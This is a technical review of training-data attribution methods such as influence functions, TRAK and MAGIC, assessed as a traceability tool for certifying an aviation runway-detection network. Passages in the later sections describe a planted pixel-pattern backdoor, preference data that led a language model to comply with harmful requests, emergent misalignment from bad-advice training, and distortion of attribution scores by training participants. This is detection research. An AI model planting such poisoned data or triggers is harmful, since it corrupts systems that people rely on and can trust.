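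Many image networks also use batch normalisation, which adjusts the values from each picture using averages over its batch. A picture's gradient then depends on the other pictures in the batch, and Nautiyal warns against using the per-example recorder with such networks. An aviation team could choose another kind of normalisation, but would have to do so before training.

### How widely influence spreads

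A trace link is useful if a reviewer can follow it to a manageable number of items. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues studied how training passages influenced language models' answers. In a model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the answer. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Influences above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight answers they plotted had a passage above 1. They concluded that the model had learned each answer from many passages together.

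If the runway camera were similar, a reviewer of the 800 most influential pictures could still miss half the positive influence or more. But the researchers called their measure very crude because it ignores negative influence, and they suspected that it made influence look more spread out than it was. Chen and colleagues later found some support for that suspicion. They found that an output's exact scores average close to zero, so the positive and negative scores nearly cancel, and a share of the positive total alone can mislead.

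Image classifiers may depend on fewer examples. Park and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a classifier's output for each test picture depends on only a few training pictures. For ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs, they kept just 1,000 scores per test picture. They chose that number because it is close to the average class size, so it doesn't measure how far influence spreads. Dropping small scores helped with 10 or 1,000 classes but not with two, and they suspect that an output depends on fewer examples when there are more classes. The runway camera has no classes, so influence on its output could be spread across many examples.

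Attribution could be even more diffuse if the developers start from a network that someone else trained on everyday photographs. Nautiyal found that when a language model was fine-tuned on a task it could already partly do, it barely depended on any single new example.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence is, on average, spread about evenly across layers, and that different layers respond to different kinds of resemblance. Using only the last layer, a common way to save time, therefore risks missing important examples.

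### What a small perception network would cost

The best published guide to computing time for a network like the runway camera's is Park and colleagues' timings on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics processor. Training one network on half the data took them about half a minute. If training the runway camera's network on all its pictures takes an hour, training it on half of them would take about half an hour, so each minute in their results becomes roughly an hour. The other entries in the last column are rough estimates based on how each method works.

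| Method | What the developers must have | CIFAR-10 time | Runway camera, one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated division, last layer only | Final weights, data | 20,000 minutes for the whole test set | 2 hours per output |
| EK-FAC | Final weights, data | Not timed | Probably less than one training run |
| TracIn, 20 networks | Checkpoints, data | 60 minutes | 60 hours |
| TRAK, 20 networks | Training program, data | 20 minutes | 20 hours |
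| Datamodels, 5,000 networks | Training program, data | 2,500 minutes | 2,500 hours |
| MAGIC | Exactly repeatable, smooth training | Not timed | Up to about 14 hours per output |
| Leaving out each picture in turn | Training program, data | Not timed | 9 years |

Even the 2,500 hours for datamodels would take only about two days on 50 rented processors, a small expense in an aircraft programme. For a large language model, a single extra training run may be impractical. Cost therefore rules out far fewer methods in aviation than in most attribution research, and a team could choose a method based on the question it needs to answer. MAGIC suits a single failed approach, if the team has prepared to use it. EK-FAC works from the final weights and data that EASA already expects applicants to archive. For a broad check of the training set, TRAK or datamodels would cover every test picture at once.

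A small network also makes direct experiments possible. The airport sign reader described earlier had about 275 training pictures, so its developers could have retrained it once without each picture. The runway camera's network has too many training pictures for that, but once somebody suspects the ones with bright approach lights, training ten networks without them takes only about ten hours.

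## How well attribution scores predict what retraining would do

Engineers can also check whether attribution scores are accurate by training new networks without certain pictures and comparing what those networks do with what the scores predicted. Removing one picture at a time would be the most direct test, but the effect is usually too small to measure, so engineers remove many at once.

Park and colleagues turned this into a standard test in 2023. They pick random parts of the training set, all the same size, and train a network on each. Most attribution methods assume that effects add up, so the prediction for each network is the sum of the scores of the examples in its training set. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results for one output:

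$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of networks and $d_j$ is the difference between network $j$'s place in the predicted order and its place in the measured order. A score of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Researchers usually average the LDS over many outputs, and Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 networks are enough.

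In an invented example, engineers train the runway network only five times, each time without a different random 1% of the pictures. They record how far one corner moves to the right in the picture from Bergen.

| Network | Predicted shift (pixels) | Place | Measured shift (pixels) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 4 | 3.0 | 5 |
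| E | 0.5 | 5 | 2.1 | 4 |

The squared differences in place add up to 8, so the LDS is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6.

The predictions here are far too small, but this doesn't lower the LDS, which depends only on how they are ranked. This also happens in practice. In *MAGIC*, the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were not even of the right order of magnitude, and the researchers had to rescale them to plot them alongside the results. An investigator therefore couldn't rely on a good LDS alone to say how far a picture had moved the corner.

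### Published scores

In *Bergson* (2026), Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues compared four attribution methods on GPT-2, a small language model that they trained further on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and averaged the results over 50 test passages. MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run, scored 0.983, and the other three all scored below 0.4. The table lists these results with other recent ones.

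| Method | Network and data | LDS | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.983 | Quirke and colleagues |
| SOURCE | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.387 | Quirke and colleagues |
| EK-FAC | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.257 | Quirke and colleagues |
| TrackStar (compressed gradients) | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.184 | Quirke and colleagues |
| MAGIC | Language model, short stories, 1% removed | 0.995 | Chen and colleagues |
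| MAGIC | Image network, CIFAR-10, 1% removed | 0.909 | Chen and colleagues |
| MAGIC | Image network, CIFAR-10, 5% removed | 0.778 | Chen and colleagues |
| MAGIC, 100 backward runs shared by 500 outputs | Image network, CIFAR-10, 1% removed | 0.454 | Chen and colleagues |
| Traceprop | Small transformer trained from scratch | 0.641 | Nautiyal |
| Traceprop | Pythia-160M, film reviews | 0.070 | Nautiyal |

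Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, because the tests remove different numbers of examples and deal with chance differently. The image network in Chen and colleagues' test, which has 10 million weights and was trained on 50,000 pictures, is the closest to the runway camera's. But it sorts pictures into classes, and none of these tests covers a network that outputs positions.

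A method's score can also vary greatly with the network. Nautiyal reports an LDS of 0.26 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 when training changed only the last layer, about 16 times the score for a network trained end to end with batch normalisation.

### What a score of 0.6 would tell an assessor

An assessor has no official minimum LDS to compare a result with, so it helps to convert the LDS into a rate of correct predictions. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, found that predicted and actual outputs roughly follow a joint normal distribution. If so, scores with an LDS of 0.6 correctly predict which of two random training sets will give the higher output about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An LDS of 0.25 corresponds to 58%, and 0.983 to 94%. Scores with an LDS of 0.6 would also account for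 a little under 40% of the variation in the output.

That helps an engineer choose which pictures to inspect, but it is weak support for a claim in a certification record that a particular picture caused a particular output. The LDS doesn't give the probability that such a claim is true.

An average LDS can also include very low scores for individual pictures. A mean of 0.6 over 500 test pictures could include 0.9 for some and 0.1 for the one from Bergen. The runway camera's engineers could measure the LDS for that picture alone by training 300 networks, each on half the data, which would take about 150 hours on one processor.

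A more serious limitation is that the test uses random training sets. Suppose that 3,000 of the 80,000 training pictures show bright approach lights. A random half of the training set will contain about 1,500 of them, and almost never fewer than 1,400. So none of the retrained networks would show what happens without those pictures, which is what an investigator who suspects the lights wants to know. A method could have a high LDS and still wrongly predict the effect of removing them all.

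*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two training sets can have the same individual scores even though their examples work together differently, so adding up the scores loses information. For example, two nearly identical frames could have the same scores whether the network needs only one of them or both.

Some evidence suggests that methods with a good LDS also produce useful lists of top-ranked examples. *LoRIF* (2026) compares the LDS with the tail-patch score, which takes less compute, needs no retraining and considers only the highest-ranked examples. The two measures agreed closely for every method except one that ranks examples by similarity in the model's internal representations.

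Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC to find the training text that most improved a 7-billion-weight language model's answers on a biosecurity test. When they retrained the model without the most influential 10% of words and word fragments, its loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. MAGIC had clearly identified text that mattered, but this experiment doesn't show whether its scores predicted how much the loss would rise.

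### Early doubts about influence functions

According to Zhu and Cangelosi, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) showed that influence estimates for neural networks could differ from the results of retraining.

Evidence for influence functions was limited when Nguyen, Seo and Oh wrote *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023). They point out that researchers usually compared estimates with retraining for only a few test examples. Koh and Liang had reported results for one, and a later paper for ten.

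Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that influence functions should not be compared with retraining, because they estimate a different quantity and estimate it well. Other researchers recommended averaging the scores over several training runs to make them more stable. Still others built methods that take more account of the training run, such as SOURCE and MAGIC.

The recent scores support part of the original criticism. EK-FAC is a much better approximation than the methods available in 2017, but it scored only 0.257 on GPT-2. SOURCE scored 0.387, and its predictions would still often be wrong. MAGIC's results suggest that the weakness comes from the approximations and the quantity they estimate, because an exact calculation of influence through the training run agrees closely with retraining.

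### When chance outweighs a single picture

Two training runs on the same pictures produce different networks. If the difference moves the corner in Bergen by two pixels, a 0.2-pixel effect from one training picture is very hard to detect.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained small image networks on 500 pictures from CIFAR-10, with and without each picture in turn. They repeated this from ten sets of starting weights and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. For each of 250,000 pairs of one training picture and one test picture, they calculated a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed.

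The p-values averaged 0.69. If the training pictures had no effect, the average would be about 0.5, so most of the individual effects were indistinguishable from noise. Keeping the starting weights the same and changing only the order of the pictures lowered the average to 0.49, still close to the no-effect average. The effects were easier to distinguish from noise for a set of 150 handwritten digits, where keeping the starting weights the same lowered the average from 0.33 to 0.025.

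The runway camera's network is trained on 80,000 pictures rather than 500, so an ordinary picture would probably affect it even less. If the networks' outputs vary with a standard deviation of two pixels, engineers would have to train about 800 networks with the picture and 800 without it for an effect of 0.2 pixels to be twice its standard error.

Nguyen and colleagues found that pairs of a training example and an output with effects well above the noise were rare, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. An aviation team could follow this advice by scoring examples in several training runs and discarding any whose score isn't consistent across them, but for many outputs it might have no examples left to report.

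Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect, but chance still lowers the LDS. Vary and colleagues give a formula for how much. If researchers train $R$ networks on each part of the data and average their outputs, then

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation they would find without noise and $\lambda$ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of training examples. (The formula is for the ordinary correlation, which is within about 0.02 of the rank correlation in their tests.)

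For an image network on CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ was 3.43. Perfect attribution scores would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the retraining results if researchers trained one network per training set, and 0.77 if they trained five. An LDS of 0.6 measured with five networks would be about 0.78 without the noise. The same scores would get only 0.37 with one network per set, so an assessor has to know how many networks the researchers trained on each set. Noise mattered much less for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, where $\lambda$ was 0.39.

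Vary and colleagues also correct for the noise. They measure how much networks trained on the same data differ, then subtract that variance before calculating the correlation. Two networks per training set are enough, and the correction reproduces the usual five-network LDS with a fifth to a half of the training runs. But the corrected LDS measures how well the scores predict the average output of many networks, not the output of a single network.

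In Nautiyal's tests on a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop had an LDS of 0.641, compared with 0.639 for LogIX and 0.001 for random scores. The difference between the two tools was well within the margin of error, so Traceprop is no more accurate than LogIX, though it needs less computing power.

Nautiyal then fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Traceprop's attribution scores reached 0.070, LogIX's 0.065 and random ones −0.014. Nautiyal estimated that even perfect scores would reach only about 0.17. That estimate has a margin of ±0.32 because it came from only ten training sets, so the experiment can't show whether the methods failed or there was almost nothing for them to detect. Nautiyal favours the second explanation, since the model could already do part of the task.

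### Attribution for one fixed run

Certification concerns one particular network, so an investigator wants to know what that network's training run would have produced without certain pictures. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) calls this single-model attribution.

They separate the expected error of a prediction into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f)$$

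Here $\hat f$ is the predicted output and $f$ is the output of a network trained on the changed data. A better method can reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the average output, but not $\operatorname{Var}(f)$, which comes from randomness in training. If the engineers repeat the run with the same starting weights and the same order of pictures, $f$ has only one possible value, so its variance is zero. They remove a picture without changing anything else about the run by leaving it in its batch and multiplying its loss by zero.

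The question then has a definite answer, and Ilyas and Engstrom claim that MAGIC predicts it almost perfectly. When they removed random 1% samples of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights. The best older method reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Part of that gap may arise because TRAK averages over several networks, while the test concerned only one.

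The claim has held up well in later tests. Quirke and colleagues, none of whom worked on MAGIC, wrote their own version of the method and got 0.983 on GPT-2. They used the original settings except for the batch size, which the original paper hadn't specified, and a small constant in the training rule, which the method is sensitive to. Chen and colleagues, who include Ilyas, averaged ten training runs on CIFAR-10 and got 0.909, a little below the original result.

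When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the pictures instead of 1%, the LDS fell to 0.778, though it stayed above 0.99 for the short stories. Like other influence estimates, MAGIC's predictions extend a straight line, so they get worse as more data are removed. The 3,000 pictures with bright approach lights make up 3.75% of the runway camera's training set, which is within the range of these tests. But the pictures resemble one another, so removing them all would probably change the network more than removing a random 3.75%.

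MAGIC also requires smooth training. The easiest way to get it, which Ilyas and Engstrom found was enough, is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting weights as the starting point. MAGIC then accounts only for what the network learned after that point. This limit would have to be stated in a certification record, because the early steps might include the picture that an investigator is looking for.

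Even an exact answer can differ from one training run to another. Suppose that removing one picture would have moved the corner three pixels to the right in the run that produced the aircraft's network, but two pixels to the left in a run from other starting weights. Both answers are correct, but an investigator who wants to explain the failure needs the one for the aircraft's network. Engineers deciding whether to leave the picture out of the next version need an average over many runs, which they can estimate by applying MAGIC to several.

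The investigator should also check whether the picture's score stands out from the other pictures' scores. If removing almost any picture would have moved the corner by three pixels, the network was sensitive to small changes in training, and blaming one picture would be misleading.

### Repeating a run exactly

A fixed run is only useful if the engineers can reproduce it. Recording the starting weights and the order of the pictures is not quite enough, because computers round numbers, and so the order in which they add them can change the total. On a computer that kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would be 100 if it added from left to right, since each 0.4 would be lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first would give 101. Graphics processors keep more digits but may add numbers in a different order each time, and training can amplify the tiny differences.

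Deng and colleagues class such effects as errors that no attribution method can remove, because they also affect the retraining used as a check. They found these effects to be small compared with the total error. The runway camera's engineers could measure them by training the network twice under identical conditions and comparing the corner positions. EASA also requires evidence that training is reproducible, which gives the engineers another reason to run this test. An applicant might meet that requirement by showing that repeated runs perform equally well, but attribution for a fixed run requires the outputs themselves to match.

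Much larger errors occur when attribution formulas assume the simple training rule but the developers used AdamW. To measure the effect of this mismatch, Deng and colleagues left an example out of a single training step, finished the run and compared the resulting change with the attribution score. The table gives the rank correlations between scores and true changes for the old formula and for their AdamW version.

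| Network and data | Step size | Old formula | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

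Each true change comes from one example at one step, so these correlations are not LDS values. The effects are very small, which makes the test harder in one respect. The test is also narrower, because a network normally sees each picture dozens of times.

For the small image network, the step size affected how well the scores predicted retraining more than the formula did. At a step size of 0.001, a common default for AdamW, even the corrected scores were almost useless. The remaining error came mostly from treating each training step's response as linear. Engineers could make attribution more accurate with a smaller step size, but they would have to train for longer and check that the network was still good enough.

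Deng and colleagues also worked out how to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. In their tests, these estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. They could be more useful to an assessor than an average LDS, because they would show which scores in a particular record are likely to be wrong.

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to influence the scores. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed that participants in training can distort the scores without making the model less accurate.

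## Whether attribution finds the training data behind a fault

An engineer with a wrong output wants to know which training examples to look at. The LDS is a poor measure of whether a method finds them, because it concerns random parts of the training set. Researchers can test this more directly by putting a known fault into the data and checking whether the method finds it, or by removing the examples that the method identifies as the cause, retraining the model and checking whether the fault goes away. Attribution is only worth using if it beats something simpler, such as sorting the examples by loss.

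### Wrong labels

Koh and Liang used influence functions in 2017 to help experts decide which labels to check first, according to *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025). The usual score for this is self-influence, the influence of a training example on the network's loss for that same example:

$$\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

A wrong label tends to score high because few other examples support it, so the network fits it only by making a special adjustment.

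Zhu and Cangelosi ranked a standard set of handwritten digits this way, without adding any errors. They inspected the top 20 and judged 16 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. That is a good yield for a few minutes of inspection, but they report no numbers for sorting by loss to compare it with.

Nautiyal compared self-influence with gradient size and loss on a model with known wrong labels. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives about 0.5. Self-influence without the Hessian and the size of each example's gradient both had an AUC of 0.795. Self-influence with TRAK's correction for curvature had an AUC of 0.781, and the loss had an AUC of 0.705.

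The two results are equal because, without the Hessian, self-influence is the dot product of the gradient with itself, which is its squared length, so both scores rank the examples in the same order. The three-point regression shows what information the gradient provides beyond the loss. Suppose the third point is labeled 6 when it should be 3.

| Point | Loss | Squared gradient | Self-influence |
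|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.41 | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| (2, 2) | 1.65 | 26.4 | 0.94 |
| (3, 6) | 1.15 | 41.3 | 1.48 |

Sorting by loss ranks (2, 2) first, even though its label is right, because the third point has pulled the line towards itself. Sorting by gradient correctly ranks the third point first, because the gradient also depends on how extreme the point's position is. Self-influence divides every squared gradient by the same curvature, 28, so the order stays the same. In a network with many weights, the curvature can change the order, but in Nautiyal's test it made the ranking slightly worse.

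All of these scores weaken if training goes on long enough, because the network eventually fits the wrong labels too, and the loss, gradients and self-influence of those examples shrink. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this effect in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, until the networks reproduced at least 99% of the wrong ones. The table gives the AUC for one network on two versions of the labels.

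| Score | What it needs | 9% of labels wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Final weights | 0.880 | 0.757 |
| Gradient size | Final weights | 0.882 | 0.748 |
| Self-influence | Final weights | 0.881 | 0.747 |
| Label-swap | Final weights | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| TracIn | Five saved copies | 0.987 | 0.934 |
| Loss after two passes | One early copy | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Confident learning | Four more networks | 0.989 | 0.967 |

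Li and colleagues' own method, label-swap, uses the pattern of an example's gradient, not its size. The pattern shows which weights the example would change most. A cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern that fits neither the dogs nor the other cats, but relabelling it "cat" makes the pattern fit the other cats. The method uses gradients but doesn't estimate an example's effect on any output, so it isn't attribution in the usual sense.

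TracIn did well at finding wrong labels, but the loss from a copy of the network saved after only two passes over the data beat it in seven of the eight comparisons that Li and colleagues made, and almost tied in the other. TracIn's advantage over self-influence therefore seems to come mostly from examining the network before it has fitted the wrong labels. An engineer can do this by saving one early copy and sorting the training examples by loss.

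The evidence for attribution is stronger on text and on systematic mistakes. In nine text tests, TracIn had an average AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.723 for label-swap and less than 0.58 for every other method that used only the final weights. When Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in a 100-class dataset to similar classes, as a confused annotator might, TracIn scored 0.709 and the final loss scored 0.590, but label-swap scored 0.935.

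Li and colleagues also removed the suspect pictures and trained again. Across 11 sets of noisy labels, test accuracy averaged 90.2% after they removed the pictures label-swap had flagged, and 85.8% after they removed the same number with the highest final loss. Removing random pictures hardly changed accuracy. Confident learning reached 90.3%. It trains several networks, each on part of the data, and flags the examples whose labels disagree with the prediction of a network that has not seen them. The comparison did not include self-influence or TracIn, so it shows that removing wrong labels helps, but not that attribution is a good way to find them.

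### Planted faults

Tailor and colleagues planted a fault that resembles the reliance on approach lights. They put a small black-and-white pixel pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and labeled each of these pictures as the next class. The trained network then misclassified nearly every test picture that contained the pattern. For each such test picture, 50 training pictures caused the error, and each attribution method could select 50 training pictures.

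| Method | Planted pictures found, of 50 |
|---|---|
| InfoLoss (Tailor and colleagues' own) | 50 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 49 |
| EK-FAC | 3 |
| Gradient products, final weights | Less than 1 |
| TRAK | Less than 1 |
| Random choice | Less than 1 |

One very simple method compares internal representations. It runs each picture through the network, takes the values from the layer before the output, and finds the training pictures whose values are most similar to the test picture's. It needs no gradients, and one pass over the training set is enough for any number of test pictures.

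EK-FAC was more useful than its three pictures suggest, because one of them was often at or near the top of its list, and an investigator who looked at the first few might have noticed the odd corner. The similarity search, though, always ranked a planted picture first. Nautiyal also found that similarity beat attribution on a planted fault, but withheld the figures because the run failed one of its own checks.

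This is probably because the network has learned to respond strongly to the pattern, so its last layers represent any two pictures that contain it similarly. Influence scores also depend on how badly the network fits each training picture, and by the end of training it fits the planted ones almost perfectly. InfoLoss does not use the fit and found every planted picture, which is consistent with this explanation, although Tailor and colleagues did not test it.

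The same methods did much better on a test that involved removing pictures and retraining. Tailor and colleagues took 100 test pictures that the network had classified correctly. For each one, they removed the training pictures that a method ranked highest within the same class, retrained the network, and checked whether it now misclassified the test picture. TRAK, which had found almost none of the planted pictures, came close to the best method here. EK-FAC was the strongest of the existing methods on pictures of clothing and on a language task. Influence scores can evidently find pictures that affect an output and still miss the pictures that introduced a fault.

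The planted pattern also makes the similarity search look better than it is, because the investigator starts from a picture that contains the pattern. But the approach in Bergen failed because the network relies on bright lights and the lights there were dim. A search for similar pictures would probably return other dim scenes, which did not cause the fault. The investigator would do better to start from a rainy night approach that the network got right and ask which pictures that success depended on. None of these experiments tests a fault that appears when a feature is missing.

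### Unwanted behaviour in language models

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, a language model whose developers publish its training data. The last stage of training used 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected. After that stage, the model complied with some harmful requests about 7% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, whereas it had almost never done so before.

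Their method is a refined similarity search. It measures the difference inside the model between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, and ranks the pairs by how closely that difference matches the change in the model's behaviour. Some of the pairs it picked out had the preference the wrong way round, with the preferred answer complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. The researchers then repeated the training with 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the total, either removed or reversed. Removing the pairs reduced harmful answers to 2.9%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced them to 1.7%.

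Xiao and Aranguri report that their method beat a gradient-based attribution method and cost about $30 in computing time instead of $320. They found this fault without looking for it, when they grouped training pairs and test prompts by similarity and read through the groups. An aviation team that did not yet suspect the approach lights would value this ability to find unsuspected faults most.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) also removed data and retrained, using four training sets in which half the examples were faulty, containing for instance bad medical advice or insecure code. Language models trained on such data often start to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the bad behaviour in every case. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples and the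 fastest similarity score took 57, yet such fast scores did about as well in many cases. The best results came from a combined method, which used influence functions to find the examples that had strengthened a particular trait inside the model rather than those that had produced one particular answer.

Findings differ on whether similarity works as well as influence functions. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which uses influence scores to suppress toxic examples during training, cites earlier studies in which influence functions did better. Which method works better probably depends on the fault. Similarity has an advantage when the training examples that caused the fault share an obvious feature with the bad output, as planted pictures do.

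The best evidence for attribution comes from a case where that kind of shortcut was of little use. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, all of them harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to about 45% of a set of unrelated questions. The researchers removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and trained 12 models for each way of choosing.

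| Examples removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| Fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful | About 45% |
| Fifth that the classifier rated least harmful | 47% |

The influence scores contained information that the classifier's ratings of the text did not. But when half the examples were good advice, the classifier separated good advice from bad almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998, against 0.917 for EK-FAC).

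Even so, the drop from 45% to 40% was small, and a model trained only on the least influential examples still misbehaved. The rankings also differed between models. Two training runs of the same model gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on one data set and sometimes negative on the others. Paulo and colleagues could not work out why the influential examples mattered. Confident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence.

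*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three attribution methods by retraining small language models on controlled sets of text. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant to the output, but they did not always contain the grammatical feature or the fact in question. An investigator may likewise see no connection between a top-ranked runway picture and a failure, and then can't tell whether the score is wrong or the connection is just hard to see.

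### What attribution would add to the data objectives

No published study appears to use attribution to find a fault in an aviation network or any other certified safety-critical system. The closest work is in robotics, where *CUPID*, a 2025 study cited by Zhu and Cangelosi, uses influence functions to choose training data, much as *GUILD* uses MAGIC.

For label quality, under DM-02, attribution adds very little so far. The applicant can check a random sample to show that the labels meet a requirement such as the two-pixel limit. If an expert checks 300 random labels and finds no errors, the applicant can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. The applicant can't get such a bound from a list of the most suspicious labels, because the list isn't a random sample.

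To find individual errors, the runway camera's engineers could use the idea behind confident learning. They would train four networks, each on three quarters of the pictures, and compare the corners that each network finds in the remaining quarter with the annotators' marks. This would take about three hours. The engineers also have a check that photo collections lack, because surveyed runway coordinates show where the corners should appear if the test aircraft recorded its position and attitude accurately. This check would catch an error that affects every label, such as one caused by a cropping script that never shifted the corners, whereas a network trained on those labels would learn the error.

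The published results may not hold for such small errors in position, or for carefully checked data. In the cleanest of Li and colleagues' noisy sets, about 5% of the labels were wrong. Their figures imply that label-swap found about a quarter of the wrong labels and confident learning about two-thirds.

Verification of the data under DM-07 happens mostly before training, when there are no network outputs to attribute. Attribution would fit better under DM-08, when the applicant reassesses the data after testing the model. Even then it can only score pictures that exist, so a shortage of pictures of some condition, which was one of the airport sign reader's main problems, is easier to find by counting. Attribution might also show that pictures which meet the same written requirement have very different effects, as the examples of bad advice did. A first step that takes less computation is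 to compare the network's error rate at different airports, which could expose the problem with the lights if the test set included an airport where they were dim.

Attribution is most useful after an occurrence. Nobody can check 80,000 pictures by hand for the cause of one missed runway, and a search for similar scenes would not find a daylight picture that affected a night-time output. An investigator would sensibly start with the similarity search, which takes minutes, then compute influence scores and look for features common to the pictures on either list. If many of those pictures showed bright approach lights, the investigator could train ten networks without the pictures that show them and see whether the failure went away. The evidence would come from that retraining, so it would hardly matter whether the lights were first suspected because of a score, a similarity search or an engineer's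 guess.

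## Testing attribution against each job of traceability

For conventional software, trace links do four jobs besides helping to find the source of a fault. Attribution could do these jobs only if someone turned its scores for single pictures into links that a reviewer can follow. In an abstract in the workshop proceedings *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), researchers asked whether safety requirements should trace to parts of a neural network or to particular training examples.

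In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) considered using software to link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. They decided against this because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer would not understand what the link connected. The paper has limited authority, since a safety conference rejected it and one reviewer found it immature, but it is the closest known precedent for replacing requirements-to-code traceability with training-data attribution.

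### A trace table made of influence scores

A stronger version would link outputs directly to training pictures, leaving out the weights. A reviewer can understand both the output, such as a runway corner in the wrong place, and the training picture, such as a runway at night in rain.

The pictures then need links to requirements. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that because a model learns its parameters from example data, tracing a parameter to a requirement requires mapping the data to requirements. DataTrace, the tagging tool built for the airport sign reader, already does this mapping. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) write in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* that developers can trace requirements to training data but not to elements of the model. Attribution would supply the missing link between the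 data and the model.

The engineers would tag every training picture with the requirement, or the region of the ODD, that it serves. For a given output, they would compute each picture's influence score, add up the scores under each tag, and divide by the total:

$$\text{share of tag } t = \frac{\sum_{i \in t} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of picture $i$. A large share would count as a trace link.

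The figures below are invented. They describe a trial version of the runway camera with only 1,000 training pictures, and its output for a test picture of a runway at night in rain. A score of +0.001 for a training picture means that the loss on the test picture would be 0.001 higher if that training picture were left out.

| Tag | Pictures | Score of each | Sum | Share of the sum | Share if averaged |
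|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | +0.001 | 0.80 | 43% | 3% |
| Dry night | 190 | +0.004 | 0.76 | 41% | 11% |
| Rainy night | 10 | +0.03 | 0.30 | 16% | 86% |

Pictures that the engineers collected for other requirements supply 84% of the support. A sound network can produce this result, because it can learn what a runway looks like in daylight and use that at night. But no threshold on the shares produces the single link to "rainy night" that an engineer would have written down. A threshold of 10% links the output to all three tags. A threshold of 20% links it to day and dry night but not to rainy night, the requirement that the test picture is meant to check, and a threshold of 42% links it only to day.

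Averaging the scores under each tag, instead of adding them, puts rainy night far ahead. *GUDA* (2026) provides some evidence for averaging. It attributes the output of image generators to groups of training images, and compares ways of combining single-image scores into group scores. Averaging either all the scores or only the ten highest worked best. Using only the highest score picked the right top group 62.5% of the time, and using the median did so 65.5% of the time.

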